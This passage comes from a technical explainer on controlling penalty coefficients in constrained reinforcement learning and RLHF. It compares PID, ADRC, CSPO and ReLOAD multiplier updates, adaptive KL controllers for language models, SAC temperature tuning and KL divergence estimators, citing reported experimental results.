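|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 3.10 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 20 | −0.25 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.85 |

The integral part barely changes, and it is still rising when the cost drops from 35 to 30. The proportional and derivative parts raise λ sharply when the cost jumps and lower it once the cost falls. Both are zero when the cost settles at the limit, so only the integral part can hold the cost there.

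### What the terms did in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues ran their main comparison on four tasks: PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2 with a limit of 50, and DoggoButton1 with a limit of 200. Without a constraint, PPO far exceeded all four limits. They varied K_I over several powers of ten, with K_P at 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs per setting. Their safety measure adds up violations over all iterations, so cost below the limit in one iteration does not offset a violation in another.

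On all four tasks, the proportional term reduced the summed violations whenever K_I was below 0.1. Above that value, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. On DoggoGoal2, combining the two terms reached final returns and summed violations that no value of K_I achieved alone. Stooke and colleagues present these results as curves but give no totals. On DoggoButton1, integral control with K_I = 0.01 oscillated at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding K_P = 1 damped the oscillations while returns stayed good.

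In one test of the derivative term, the cost limit was loosened by hand during training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. After the change, the cost rose more gradually and overshot the new limit less with the term than without it. The slower rise gives someone monitoring a system more time to step in.

OmniSafe's *Case Study* measures oscillation in two other ways: the largest violation during training, and how often the cost stays below the limit. It covers several algorithms, trained on four tasks for 10 million steps with five random seeds. PPO with the basic update often had extreme values, and the PID version reduced them markedly. However, the study first removed data more than three standard deviations from the mean, which can exclude some of the extremes the first measure is meant to capture.

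### Why a faster multiplier swung less

One of Stooke and colleagues' results seems to contradict the spring equation. In the worked example, a larger α makes the swings larger, but on DoggoGoal2, with no proportional term, raising K_I made the cost swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared. The final returns fell as K_I rose.

Part of the explanation is that the equation ignores the lower bound of zero on λ. With α = 100, λ rises to about 20 and drives the robot's cost down to 2.6. λ then falls back to zero while the cost is still below 3. After that, only the reward pushes the speed up, at a rate that does not depend on α. When the cost rises past 6 again, λ starts from zero but grows so quickly that the cost peaks at about 6.4. Without the bound, λ would have become negative and rewarded the robot for extra cost, and the cost would have reached 8.9.

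The faster multiplier therefore allows a smaller violation after the first correction than α = 4 does, 6.4 instead of 6.8, but it first pushes the cost down to 2.6 instead of 4.2. At a cost of 2.6, the robot's reward is only about 11, compared with 21 at the limit.

Real training also differs from the example in that PPO's limit on each policy update, together with the division by 1 + λ, bounds how far even a huge penalty can move the policy in one iteration. The measured cost is also noisy, so a fast multiplier keeps reacting to random variation. Stooke and colleagues plotted the share of the training signal that goes to cost, λ/(1 + λ), over the first 500 iterations on DoggoButton1. This share jumped between its extremes with K_I = 0.1 and no proportional term, but stayed fairly steady with K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term. They argue that the jumps lowered returns by interrupting the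 learning of reward.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a very fast multiplier approximates an on–off switch, even when the cost estimates are exact. For a fixed policy, the multiplier's objective is linear in λ, so its minimum is at zero when the cost is below the limit and at the highest allowed λ when the cost is above it. The paper adds a quadratic term to the objective, which makes λ change continuously with the cost.

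*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) found that momentum, another common way to smooth an optimiser, fails to stabilise multipliers where a proportional term succeeds. λ already lags the violation because it is a sum of past gradients, and momentum adds more delay by averaging those gradients. In Section 2's Adam example, the same kind of delay kept λ rising for 17 updates after the violation had ended.

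### Estimating the disturbance

PID control has three gains to choose, and the right values depend on the task. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) instead. ADRC treats everything that affects the cost, apart from the penalty, as a single disturbance f, including the influence of the reward, changes in the policy's behaviour and measurement noise. The controller estimates f and sets the penalty to cancel it.

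The method models the cost like the position of a moving object. In the version in the paper's appendix, the cost's acceleration is f − λ, where f is a disturbance and λ is the multiplier. An observer compares how the cost's rate of change has moved with how λ should have moved it, and uses the difference to update its estimate of f. A gain ω sets how fast the estimate adapts. The controller then sets λ to the estimate of f plus corrections for how far the cost and its rate of change are from a target path.

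That path is the method's other new part. Early policies may be far above the limit, and closing the gap at once would require a very large penalty. ADRC instead tracks a temporary limit r(t) that starts at the current cost and tightens smoothly to d:

r(t) = d + [(J₀ − d) + (v₀ + c(J₀ − d))t] e^(−ct)

Here J₀ is the starting cost, v₀ its initial rate of change and c the tightening speed. Suppose the cost starts at 85 and is not yet changing, the final limit d is 25, and c is 0.1 per update. The temporary limit is about 69 after 10 updates, 49 after 20 and 27 after 50. ADRC moves this temporary limit automatically, but a person still chooses d.

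The ADRC rule is a PID rule that follows a moving target r(t) instead of d. If k_p and k_d are the two correction gains, the rule's proportional gain is k_p + ωk_d, its integral gain is ωk_p and its derivative gain is ω + k_d. Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on ω that guarantees stability in their simplified model. They estimate this bound during training from changes in the measured cost, so the three PID gains adapt together.

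The main ADRC experiments used three simulated robots (Car, Racecar and Ant) on four tasks each (Goal, Button, Push and Circle), with a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. The robots were trained with four learning algorithms: PPO, its predecessor TRPO, and DDPG and TD3, which reuse stored experience. The baselines were the basic update with a step size of 0.035 and PID with gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01. ADRC used k_p = 0.1, so its integral gain exceeded that of the PID baseline whenever ω was above 0.1. The comparison therefore reflects the size of the gains as well as the controller design.

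The abstract reports that ADRC reduces the violation rate (the share of training episodes over the limit) by up to 74%, the size of violations by up to 89% and average cost by up to 67%. These figures match one comparison with PID in a sensitivity test, for PPO on RacecarGoal with k_p lowered to 0.01. ADRC had a violation rate of 20.4% against PID's 79.3%, an average violation of 2.5 against 23.9, and an average cost of 15.4 against 46.4. However, the appendix lists the same three ADRC numbers under TRPO on CarPush. For PPO on RacecarGoal it lists 23.8%, 4.3 and 19.4, which would make the reductions about 70%, 82% and 58%.

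The main results are more modest. On the Car and Racecar tasks, the median reduction in the violation rate relative to PID was about a third with either PPO or TRPO. With DDPG and TD3, the rate often changed little and sometimes rose.

| Algorithm and task | Violation rate, PID | Violation rate, ADRC | Average cost, PID | Average cost, ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarCircle | 52.8% | 21.4% | 31.2 | 18.9 |
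| PPO, RacecarGoal | 72.3% | 47.1% | 49.0 | 30.1 |
| PPO, RacecarButton | 97.4% | 81.2% | 103.2 | 59.1 |
| TRPO, RacecarPush | 40.1% | 26.1% | 24.5 | 18.3 |
| DDPG, CarCircle | 39.8% | 51.5% | 30.9 | 23.8 |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 73.3% | 71.2% | 41.6 | 39.7 |

In the DDPG row, ADRC exceeded the limit more often but by less. On RacecarGoal and RacecarButton with PPO, its average cost over training was still above 25. The baselines rarely violated the limit on most of the Ant tasks, so there was little to improve. The main exceptions were AntCircle and, with TD3, AntGoal, where the violation rate was 18.7% with PID and 1.5% with ADRC.

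Lower cost sometimes came with lower reward. On a task that limits the speed of a simulated hopping robot, ADRC with TRPO reduced the violation rate during training from 39.3% to 0.9%, but also the average reward from 1,448 to 1,081. The average cost was 12.0, less than half the limit. But in a separate test of the trained policies on the same robot, ADRC had the higher reward, 1,384 compared with 1,038.

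ADRC's moving target and adaptive gain both seem to help. With PPO on RacecarGoal, the full method had a violation rate of 33.1%, compared with 79.3% for PID. Removing one of the two components raised ADRC's rate to 54.1%, and removing the other raised it to 65.4%, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about which is which. The method still needs tuning, since with k_p = 1 its violation rate with PPO on CarPush was 86.1%, compared with 67.3% for PID.

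### Scaling the correction to the constraint

A controller with a fixed proportional gain applies the same correction to a violation of 10 whether removing it would take a small or a large change in the policy. Constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (*CSPO*; Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) scales the correction to how sensitive the cost is to the policy's parameters.

To a first approximation, the shortest step back to the limit has length

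violation / ‖∇g‖

where ∇g is the gradient of the cost with respect to the parameters. For the delivery robot at x = 5, the violation is 4 and the gradient is 2, so the distance is 2, which is exactly how far the speed must fall. CSPO aims to remove only a fraction a of the violation, because noisy gradients make a full step risky. When the cost is above the limit, it replaces λ in the policy update with

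λ + a × violation / ‖∇g‖²

The extra term is zero when the cost is at or below the limit, so it is a proportional term that acts only on violations and sets its own gain. The correction also does not depend on the units of cost. If every cost and the limit grow tenfold, so do the violation and the gradient, and the extra term moves the policy by the same amount as before.

The correction is zero wherever the limit holds, so it does not change the constrained problem's solutions. Belouadah and colleagues also prove that training approaches a point that nearly satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, although with a neural network that point may not be the best policy.

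The CSPO paper compares the method with 11 others on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, using a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. On PointGoal, CSPO had a return of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, while PPO with the basic update had a return of 21.8 at a cost of 22.0. On CarGoal, the basic update had a slightly higher return than CSPO, 27.7 compared with 27.1, but its cost of 26.8 was over the limit, while CSPO's was 24.0. On HalfCheetah, CSPO had a much lower return than several other methods that met the limit. Its return was 2,008 at a cost of 15.5, compared with 2,798 for PID at a cost of 24.2.

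Part of CSPO's advantage over the basic update comes from having an immediate penalty. APPO, an earlier method whose quadratic penalty is not scaled to the gradient, earned 23.1 on PointGoal and 26.0 on CarGoal while meeting both limits. Scaling the penalty therefore adds only about 3% to 4% on these tasks.

Belouadah and colleagues also measured how many epochs the policy needed to return below the limit after a violation. On a simulated humanoid, CSPO took an average of 2.3 epochs where the cost was least sensitive to the policy's parameters and 6.2 where it was most sensitive. The slower recovery is intended, because a strong correction where the cost is highly sensitive could push it far below the limit and lose reward. The scaling relies on accurate gradients, and they acknowledge that sparse or abrupt costs can make the gradients noisy.

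Other recent work also uses immediate corrections. Some methods use a neural network to learn a separate multiplier for each state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes oscillation worse, partly because the network can spread a high penalty from a hazard to safe states nearby. The paper's remedy includes feedback that responds immediately to the current violation. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) computes a provisional penalty from the stored multiplier and the latest violation. It then updates the stored multiplier with the difference between that multiplier and the provisional penalty, rather than with the raw violation. This helps an outdated penalty fade once the policy is safe.

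### Making the final policy converge

Section 2 described a multiplier that hovers around its correct value while the policy switches between one that exceeds the cost limit and one that falls below it. Optimisation theory distinguishes average-iterate convergence, in which the average of all the policies so far approaches the solution, from last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy does. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) explains that ordinary gradient methods guarantee only average-iterate convergence for constrained problems of this kind.

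The oscillation arises because a policy's expected return and cost are both linear in how often it visits each state and takes each action there, so this form of the problem has no curvature to damp the swings. In the simplest example, one player chooses x to make the product xy small and another chooses y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0, but each gradient step is at right angles to the direction of the solution. With step size η, each simultaneous update multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²), so the players spiral outwards however small η is.

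An average of policies is hard to use in practice. One could store many policies and draw one at random for each run. But averaging the weights of neural networks does not average their behaviour, and it did not converge in Moskovitz and colleagues' tests. Averaging learning curves over several runs can also hide oscillation. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker with a limit on its height, the averaged curve looked stable, but within a single run the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground.

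ReLOAD uses optimistic updates, which replace the latest gradient with twice the latest gradient minus the previous one. For the multiplier, this gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d) + η(J_C − previous J_C))

Summed over training, the new last term contributes η times the current cost plus a constant, so the multiplier's update is proportional–integral control with equal gains. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves a more general equivalence that also covers the classic method of adding a squared violation to the objective. This equivalence holds when training takes one gradient step at a time, as is common in deep learning.

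The policy's update must be optimistic as well. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the final iterate can fail to converge if only one of the two players is optimistic. In the xy example, one optimistic player roughly cancels the outward spiral, but the players keep circling instead of moving inwards. This result does not rule out PID control, whose proportional gain can be larger than its integral gain. In the same example, a proportional gain larger than the step size makes the players spiral inwards when the steps are small.

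ReLOAD therefore applies the same formula to the policy's value estimates, using twice the current estimate minus the previous one. Both estimates must cover the same states and actions, so the algorithm keeps a copy of the previous value network and runs it on the current batch. ReLOAD also needs a trust region, which limits how far each update can move the policy. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed this limit in a two-state test problem, training no longer converged.

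ReLOAD proves last-iterate convergence for the problem written in terms of visit frequencies. For neural network policies, it has only experimental evidence. In one test, an agent had to catch falling balls while limiting its time on the left side of the screen. With the ordinary method, the agent alternated between catching the balls but staying on the left too long, and ignoring the balls that fell there. With ReLOAD, it stayed on the right until the last moment and then made a quick trip to the left. In the height-limited walker task, the ReLOAD agent learned to walk on its knees.

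On all five robot tasks tested, ReLOAD scored higher at the end of training than both PID control and a fixed multiplier set to the average of the final values from ordinary training. The tasks were chosen because standard agents oscillated on them, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other tasks. The fixed multiplier's weaker results fit the argument in Section 1 that even the correct multiplier may not single out the best policy. Section 5 covers optimistic updates for language models.

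### The price in extra settings

Each method removes some of the lag in dual ascent, but most of them also give the designer more to choose.

| Method | Numbers to choose besides the cost limit | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Dual ascent | Step size, starting λ | None |
| PID | Three gains, two smoothing weights, the interval for measuring a rise in cost | None |
| ADRC | Two gains, tightening speed, PID's smoothing settings | Estimating ω from past costs |
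| CSPO | Step size, starting λ, fraction a, smoothing and clipping of the gradient scale | One extra gradient per iteration |
| ReLOAD | Step size, starting λ | A copy of the previous value network, a trust region |

Any of these methods can also cap λ. Some of the extra parameters have natural defaults. Belouadah and colleagues used a = 0.85 for walking and running tasks and 0.3 for navigation, but also propose setting a to the violation divided by the limit, capped at 1. ReLOAD adds no new gain, but its second value network takes extra memory and computation.

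Researchers disagree about how much tuning PID needs. Stooke and colleagues set the gains by hand and found that the proportional term made the choice of K_I less critical. Zhang and colleagues found PID very sensitive to K_D. With PPO on CarPush, lowering K_D from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the average cost from 34.7 to 121.5. Some of this increase may be chance, because the basic update, which has no derivative term, averaged a cost of 25.9 on the same task.

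A poorly tuned controller can do worse than the basic update it replaces. In Belouadah and colleagues' comparison, PID had a return of 6.4 on PointGoal, less than a third of the basic update's return, and its cost was slightly over the limit. Stooke and colleagues had found that a proportional term reduced summed violations on a task from the same family, but with different gains, network and training setup. Section 6 discusses a broader comparison of update rules across 2,480 training runs.

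## Controllers that hold a policy at a set divergence

The constraints in Section 3 limited a policy's behavior in its environment, such as how often it hit obstacles. The same feedback loop can limit how far a policy moves from another policy, as measured by KL divergence. Researchers measure this distance from two different reference policies, depending on their purpose.

### Distance from the last policy and from the first

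PPO updates the policy several times on each batch of data. The data come from the old policy, so the estimated advantages become unreliable as the new policy moves away from it. Penalising divergence from the previous policy keeps each update small enough for the data to stay useful, and a penalty on divergence from a frozen reference policy limits the total drift over training.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, write both penalties into one objective:

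average of (ρ × advantage) − β_prev KL(previous, new) − β_ref KL(new, reference)

Here ρ is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the previous policy's. KL divergence averages over the choices of whichever policy comes first in the brackets, so the last term is large when the new policy often takes actions that the reference almost never takes.

Limiting each update does not limit the total drift. Suppose the policy is a normal distribution and every update shifts its mean by the same amount in the same direction. The divergence grows with the square of the total shift, so 100 updates of 0.01 nats each leave the policy 100 nats from where it started. A limit on total drift still allows large single updates, because two policies can both be 5 nats from the reference and be very different from each other.

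### PPO's adaptive penalty

TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, imposes the limit on each update as a hard constraint. The theory behind TRPO actually suggests a penalty, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, explain that a single β rarely works across different problems, or even throughout one training run. Their paper includes a version of PPO that adjusts β after every policy update. It measures the divergence d between the previous policy and the new one, and compares it with a target:

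- if d < target / 1.5, halve β
- if d > target × 1.5, double β

With a target of 0.01 nats, β stays the same when d is between about 0.0067 and 0.015. The size of a miss doesn't affect the adjustment, so divergences of 0.016 and 0.16 both double β. Ten doublings multiply β by 1,024, so its starting value hardly matters. Schulman and colleagues chose the factors 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and found that the algorithm was not very sensitive to them. In rare cases, an update still missed the target by a wide margin.

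"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared this rule with a fixed β and with clipping, which removes the incentive to move ρ outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The paper tested each setting with three runs on each of seven simulated robot tasks. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on a task gets 1.

| Method | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Range of ±0.1, ±0.2, ±0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
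| Adaptive β | Target of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed β | β of 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| No clipping or penalty | None | −0.39 |

The best adaptive setting beat the best fixed one by only 0.02, and clipping beat both. Clipping became the typical form of PPO, and most later work on language models builds on it.

Colletti and Holzinger (2026) proved in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty with a different coefficient for each sample reproduces the gradient of the clipped objective exactly. The coefficient is zero while ρ stays within the clipping range. Once an action's probability has moved too far in the direction its advantage favours, the coefficient jumps to the value that cancels the gradient. The two versions had indistinguishable training curves on five simulated robot tasks. Clipping thus adjusts a penalty immediately for each action, whereas the 2017 rule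 waits for the average divergence of a whole update. However, clipping does not aim at any particular average divergence.

### A controller for the distance from the reference

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied adaptive control to the other distance in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue passages in a given style and to summarise articles. The reward was the reward model's score minus the usual KL penalty. The penalty also helped define the style tasks. Labellers judged only the style, and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

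For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β. But runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. A policy that moves further from the reference can earn a higher score at the price of less natural text, so a run that ends at 12 nats may outscore one that ends at 4 nats without any improvement in the method. In other experiments they therefore fixed the divergence and let β vary:

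e = (KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β × (1 + 0.1e)

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β grows by 2% per update. If the divergence stays at 9, β doubles after about 35 updates (1.02³⁵ ≈ 2). β would grow at the same rate if the divergence were 90 nats. The correction is proportional to the error when the divergence is within 20% of the target, between 4.8 and 7.2 nats, so a measurement of 6.6 nats raises β by 1%.

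This is far slower than the 2017 rule, which doubles β in one update. A slow controller may still be fast enough, because total drift builds up over many updates. The style runs used 2 million responses in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches. If β changes once per batch, 35 updates are less than 2% of the run.

Ziegler and colleagues still had to choose the target, but the controller let them give several runs the same one, such as 8 nats for a smaller model with 124 million parameters. They could then compare reward models trained on different numbers of preference judgements.

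Later projects changed the details. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) generally used a gain of 0.2 instead of 0.1, so β can double in about 18 updates. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power-converter circuits, multiplies β by exp(gain × (KL − target)). It keeps β between a lower and an upper bound instead of clipping the error.

### How it differs from dual ascent

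Each update multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e, which adds about 0.1e to ln β because ln(1 + 0.1e) is about 0.1e. The controller is therefore dual ascent on the logarithm of the multiplier, with a relative error and a cap on the size of each step. Ziegler and colleagues call it a "log-space proportional controller" because each change in ln β is proportional to the error. In the terms of Section 3, though, it is an integral controller, because ln β stores the sum of past errors. It can therefore oscillate.

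Multiplicative updates work well when the right size for the coefficient is unknown. With a step size of 0.01 and a divergence 3 nats over the target, ordinary dual ascent adds 0.03 to β per update. That would quadruple a β of 0.01 in one update, but doubling a β of 10 would take more than 300. Ziegler and colleagues' controller takes 35 updates to double either value. It also keeps β positive without a floor, although β can never reach exactly zero.

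The target also has a different purpose from a cost limit. A collision limit of 25 is a ceiling, so a robot that has 10 collisions is acceptable, but Ziegler and colleagues wanted their runs to end at the target. When the divergence is below the target, the controller lowers β, and training on the reward moves the policy further from the reference. The controller cannot push the policy away by itself, because β cannot be negative, but higher scores are almost always available further from the reference.

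In practice, the target therefore acts as an equality constraint. Ordinary dual ascent also brings a binding constraint up to its limit, so the difference comes more from the quantities being controlled than from the formulas. A controller with a target of 6 nats will hold the divergence at about 6, even if 3 would have been preferable. Section 6 covers how to choose the target, and Section 8 covers policies that exploit the reward model while staying close to the reference.

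### The same loop for randomness

A similar controller is standard in robotics, where it keeps a policy random enough to explore. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains the policy to maximise reward plus α times entropy, where entropy is the average of −ln π(action) and the weight α is called the temperature. With n possible actions, the policy's divergence from one that chooses uniformly at random is ln n minus its entropy, so setting a minimum entropy also sets a maximum divergence.

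The right temperature, like the fixed weights in Section 1, depends on the scale of the reward. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, point out that the size of the reward also changes during training, because the policy improves. A temperature that is right at the start can be wrong later. They therefore require a minimum average entropy and treat α as its multiplier:

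α ← α + η(minimum entropy − measured entropy)

The entropy requirement applies to the average over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random where several actions are about equally good. Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence theory for such updates assumes convexity, which neural networks lack. The automatic temperature still worked well on all their simulated tasks, while a fixed temperature had to be tuned separately for each one.

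According to *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (Kobayashi, 2023), common implementations update ln α instead of α. Each update then multiplies the temperature α by exp(η × error), the same form as PowerGenie's rule for β.

Kobayashi mainly argues that SAC's minimum on entropy also acts as an equality constraint. Whenever the entropy is above the minimum, the update lowers α, and the entropy falls until it reaches the minimum. For a robot with six motors, the minimum is usually set to −6 (the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative), while the most random policy possible has an entropy of about 4.2. Kobayashi says that pulling the entropy down to the minimum defeats the purpose of SAC, which was supposed to make the policy as random as the task allows.

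Whether it is a defect for entropy to stay at its minimum depends on the goal. Haarnoja and colleagues expected the constraint to be tight, because the policy with the highest return is deterministic and any extra randomness reduces reward. Entropy at the minimum is therefore the correct solution to the problem they posed. Kobayashi, however, also values entropy because it makes a robot more robust to disturbances.

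His remedy adds a learned margin to the minimum entropy, with a separate value for each state. If the entropy differs from the minimum plus the margin by more than a set tolerance, the margin moves towards the measured entropy. Otherwise the margin slowly shrinks. The working target therefore adjusts automatically, but a person still sets the minimum. In simulated tests with hopping, running and four-legged robots, the modified SAC was more robust to adversarial disturbances.

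Other methods restrict the temperature α instead. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses a target entropy of −1.8 to train an underwater vehicle to follow pipelines, and keeps α at or above 0.018. The policy therefore still gets some reward for randomness even when its entropy is above the target.

### A penalty that arrives late

A controller that moves β by at most 2% per update can lag far behind changes in the policy. Language model training starts with the policy identical to the reference, so the divergence is zero and the controller begins by lowering β. After 100 updates with the divergence well below the target, β has fallen to 13% of its starting value. If the divergence then rises above the target, β needs about 100 updates at the maximum rate to return to its starting value, and the divergence can keep rising in the meantime.

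The loop can also swing around the target for the reason given in Section 3. Suppose the policy is a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the score rises in proportion to its mean, and the policy closes a small fraction r of the gap to the best mean for the current β in each update. Let y be the relative deviation of the mean from its final value. Close to the target, a gain of 0.1 gives

d²y/dt² + r dy/dt + 0.2r y = 0

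where t counts updates. This is another spring with friction, and it oscillates whenever r is below 0.8. With r = 0.02, the divergence swings around the target about once every 100 updates, and each peak is about 37% as high as the one before.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports a training run in which a KL penalty seems to have caused the reward to collapse. The run used PPO, with Ziegler and colleagues' controller and a starting β of 0.05, to train a 125-million-parameter model on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Partway through, the reward began to fall. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the policy having moved so far from the reference that the KL term dominated the reward. At β = 0.05, for example, a divergence of 6 nats subtracts 0.3 from the reward, and 30 nats subtract 1.5. If the divergence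 stays at 30 nats, the controller doubles the penalty to 3 within 35 more updates, and training then mostly pulls the policy back towards the reference.

Without a KL penalty, PPO reached a higher reward, but at a much higher divergence. The proposed method, Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), keeps the penalty weight fixed. For each token, it computes a target log probability, equal to the reference's log probability plus the advantage divided by the penalty weight, and trains the policy to minimise the squared difference from that target. The same model trained with APA had steadier divergence, and its reward did not drop as it had with PPO.

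This is weak evidence against adaptive control. The comparison of PPO with and without the controller used one small model and one random seed. It did not include PPO with a fixed β, so it cannot separate the effect of adapting β from the effect of having a KL penalty at all. Zhu and colleagues also saw instability in PPO without the controller. In their wider comparison, which used three seeds, PPO became more stable as models grew, and at 6 billion parameters it controlled the divergence slightly better than APA did.

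### Noisy measurements of divergence

A controller also needs a good estimate of the divergence. The exact divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. The usual method is to sample responses from the policy and average the log of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. This estimate is correct on average but can be far off for a small sample. In Section 1's example with two replies, where the divergence was 0.19 nats, a single sample gives either 0.47 or −0.92, although a divergence can never be negative.

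Clipping limits the damage from one bad estimate, which can change β by at most 2%. But it also means that the controller no longer responds to the average estimate. Suppose the target is 6 nats and the estimates are 5 in nine batches out of ten and 15 in the tenth, for an average of 6. Each low estimate lowers β by about 1.7%, while the high one raises it by only 2%, so β falls by about 12% every ten updates. β stops falling only after the true average rises above the target.

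Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise by using the probabilities that the models already compute for every possible next token. The usual estimate uses only the probabilities of the token the policy chose. Their estimator computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each position and adds up the results along the sampled response. It is still correct on average, is never negative, and never has a higher variance than the usual estimate. The extra computation is small compared with generating the text.

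In a test on a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews, with 512 prompts and one response per prompt, the usual estimate averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. The new estimate had the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.11. A popular alternative that John Schulman proposed in 2020, which also never goes negative, did much worse. It averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54, because a few responses that were likely under the reference but very unlikely under the policy produced enormous values.

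Lower noise also helped training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each of the two estimators, using coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1. The new estimator produced 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence, and 95% of those with divergences below 5 nats. Here the estimator changed the policy's training gradient, so the result does not show how much an adaptive controller would gain from better measurements.

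An estimator of the KL divergence can give the correct value but the wrong gradient. Standard RLHF subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) usually adds it directly to the loss instead. GRPO resembles PPO but needs no value network, because it scores several responses to the same prompt against each other.

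*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) analyzes how the choice of KL estimator and its position, in the reward or in the loss, affect the gradient. The plain log ratio, known as k1, gives the correct gradient when it is part of the reward. In the loss, its average gradient is zero, because increasing the probability of some responses must decrease that of others by the same total. The penalty then adds noise without pulling the policy back, and a controller cannot correct this by raising β because the average gradient remains zero.

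GRPO uses Schulman's k3 estimator, which gives a biased gradient whether it is in the reward or the loss. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that k3 made training unstable for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several passes. With k1 in the loss, the estimated divergence fell sharply below zero and the gradients exploded. Training stayed stable with k2, half the squared log ratio, which has the correct gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) instead corrects k3 by multiplying it by a probability ratio that equals 1 when the algorithm computes the loss but still contributes to the gradient.

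### What recent projects use

Papers from 2025 and 2026 variously use an adaptive β, a fixed β or no KL term. *PowerGenie* is the only example here that adjusts β to hold a target divergence. All the examples are research projects on particular methods or applications, and none describes how a large AI company trains its main models.

Fixed KL coefficients (β) can differ by a factor of 1,000 between papers. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for assisting with peer review, uses 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this. However, the right β depends partly on the scale of the reward and on whether the code sums or averages the divergence over tokens.

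A larger KL penalty can make training less stable. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared a β of 0.001 with GRPO's original default of 0.04. With the higher value, the model produced long and often nonsensical responses for about 200 steps before it recovered. The lower value scored only 0.7 to 2.4 points higher on three of four tests, and slightly lower on the fourth.

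*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, has no KL term because the policy and a reference model did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs. Training still clips the probability ratio, which limits each update but not the total drift.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that limiting each update can matter even without a reference model. Its GRPO baseline trains small models from scratch and penalises the distance from the policy that generated the data, with β = 0.04. Without this penalty, the model's errors increased during training on tasks that give a reward only at the end. The paper uses a much smaller coefficient, 0.001, in a separate test of a language model on school mathematics problems.

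Other researchers drop the reference penalty because it slows learning. *APO* (2025) tested this with a model that reasons about images. Without the penalty, the model improved faster on a reasoning test at first but later got worse, while the penalised model kept improving steadily. The penalised model was also consistently better on general benchmarks, which suggests staying near the reference helped preserve earlier abilities.

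*GuirlVG* (2025) varies the KL penalty without aiming for a target divergence. It trains a model to locate items on a computer screen and multiplies β by the response's reward divided by the highest possible reward. The penalty therefore ranges from zero for a response with no reward to full strength for one with the maximum reward. This is meant to restrain the policy more where the reward would otherwise change it more. The scaling gave the best results of the settings tested, but β doesn't depend on the measured divergence, so the policy can end up at any distance from the reference.

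### A separate coefficient for each example

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. It trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, let z be the log of the ratio between the policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, and let γ be the same quantity for the reference. DPO treats the probability that people prefer the first response as

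1 / (1 + exp(−β(z − γ)))

and trains the policy to make the observed preferences likely. The same β applies to every pair throughout training.

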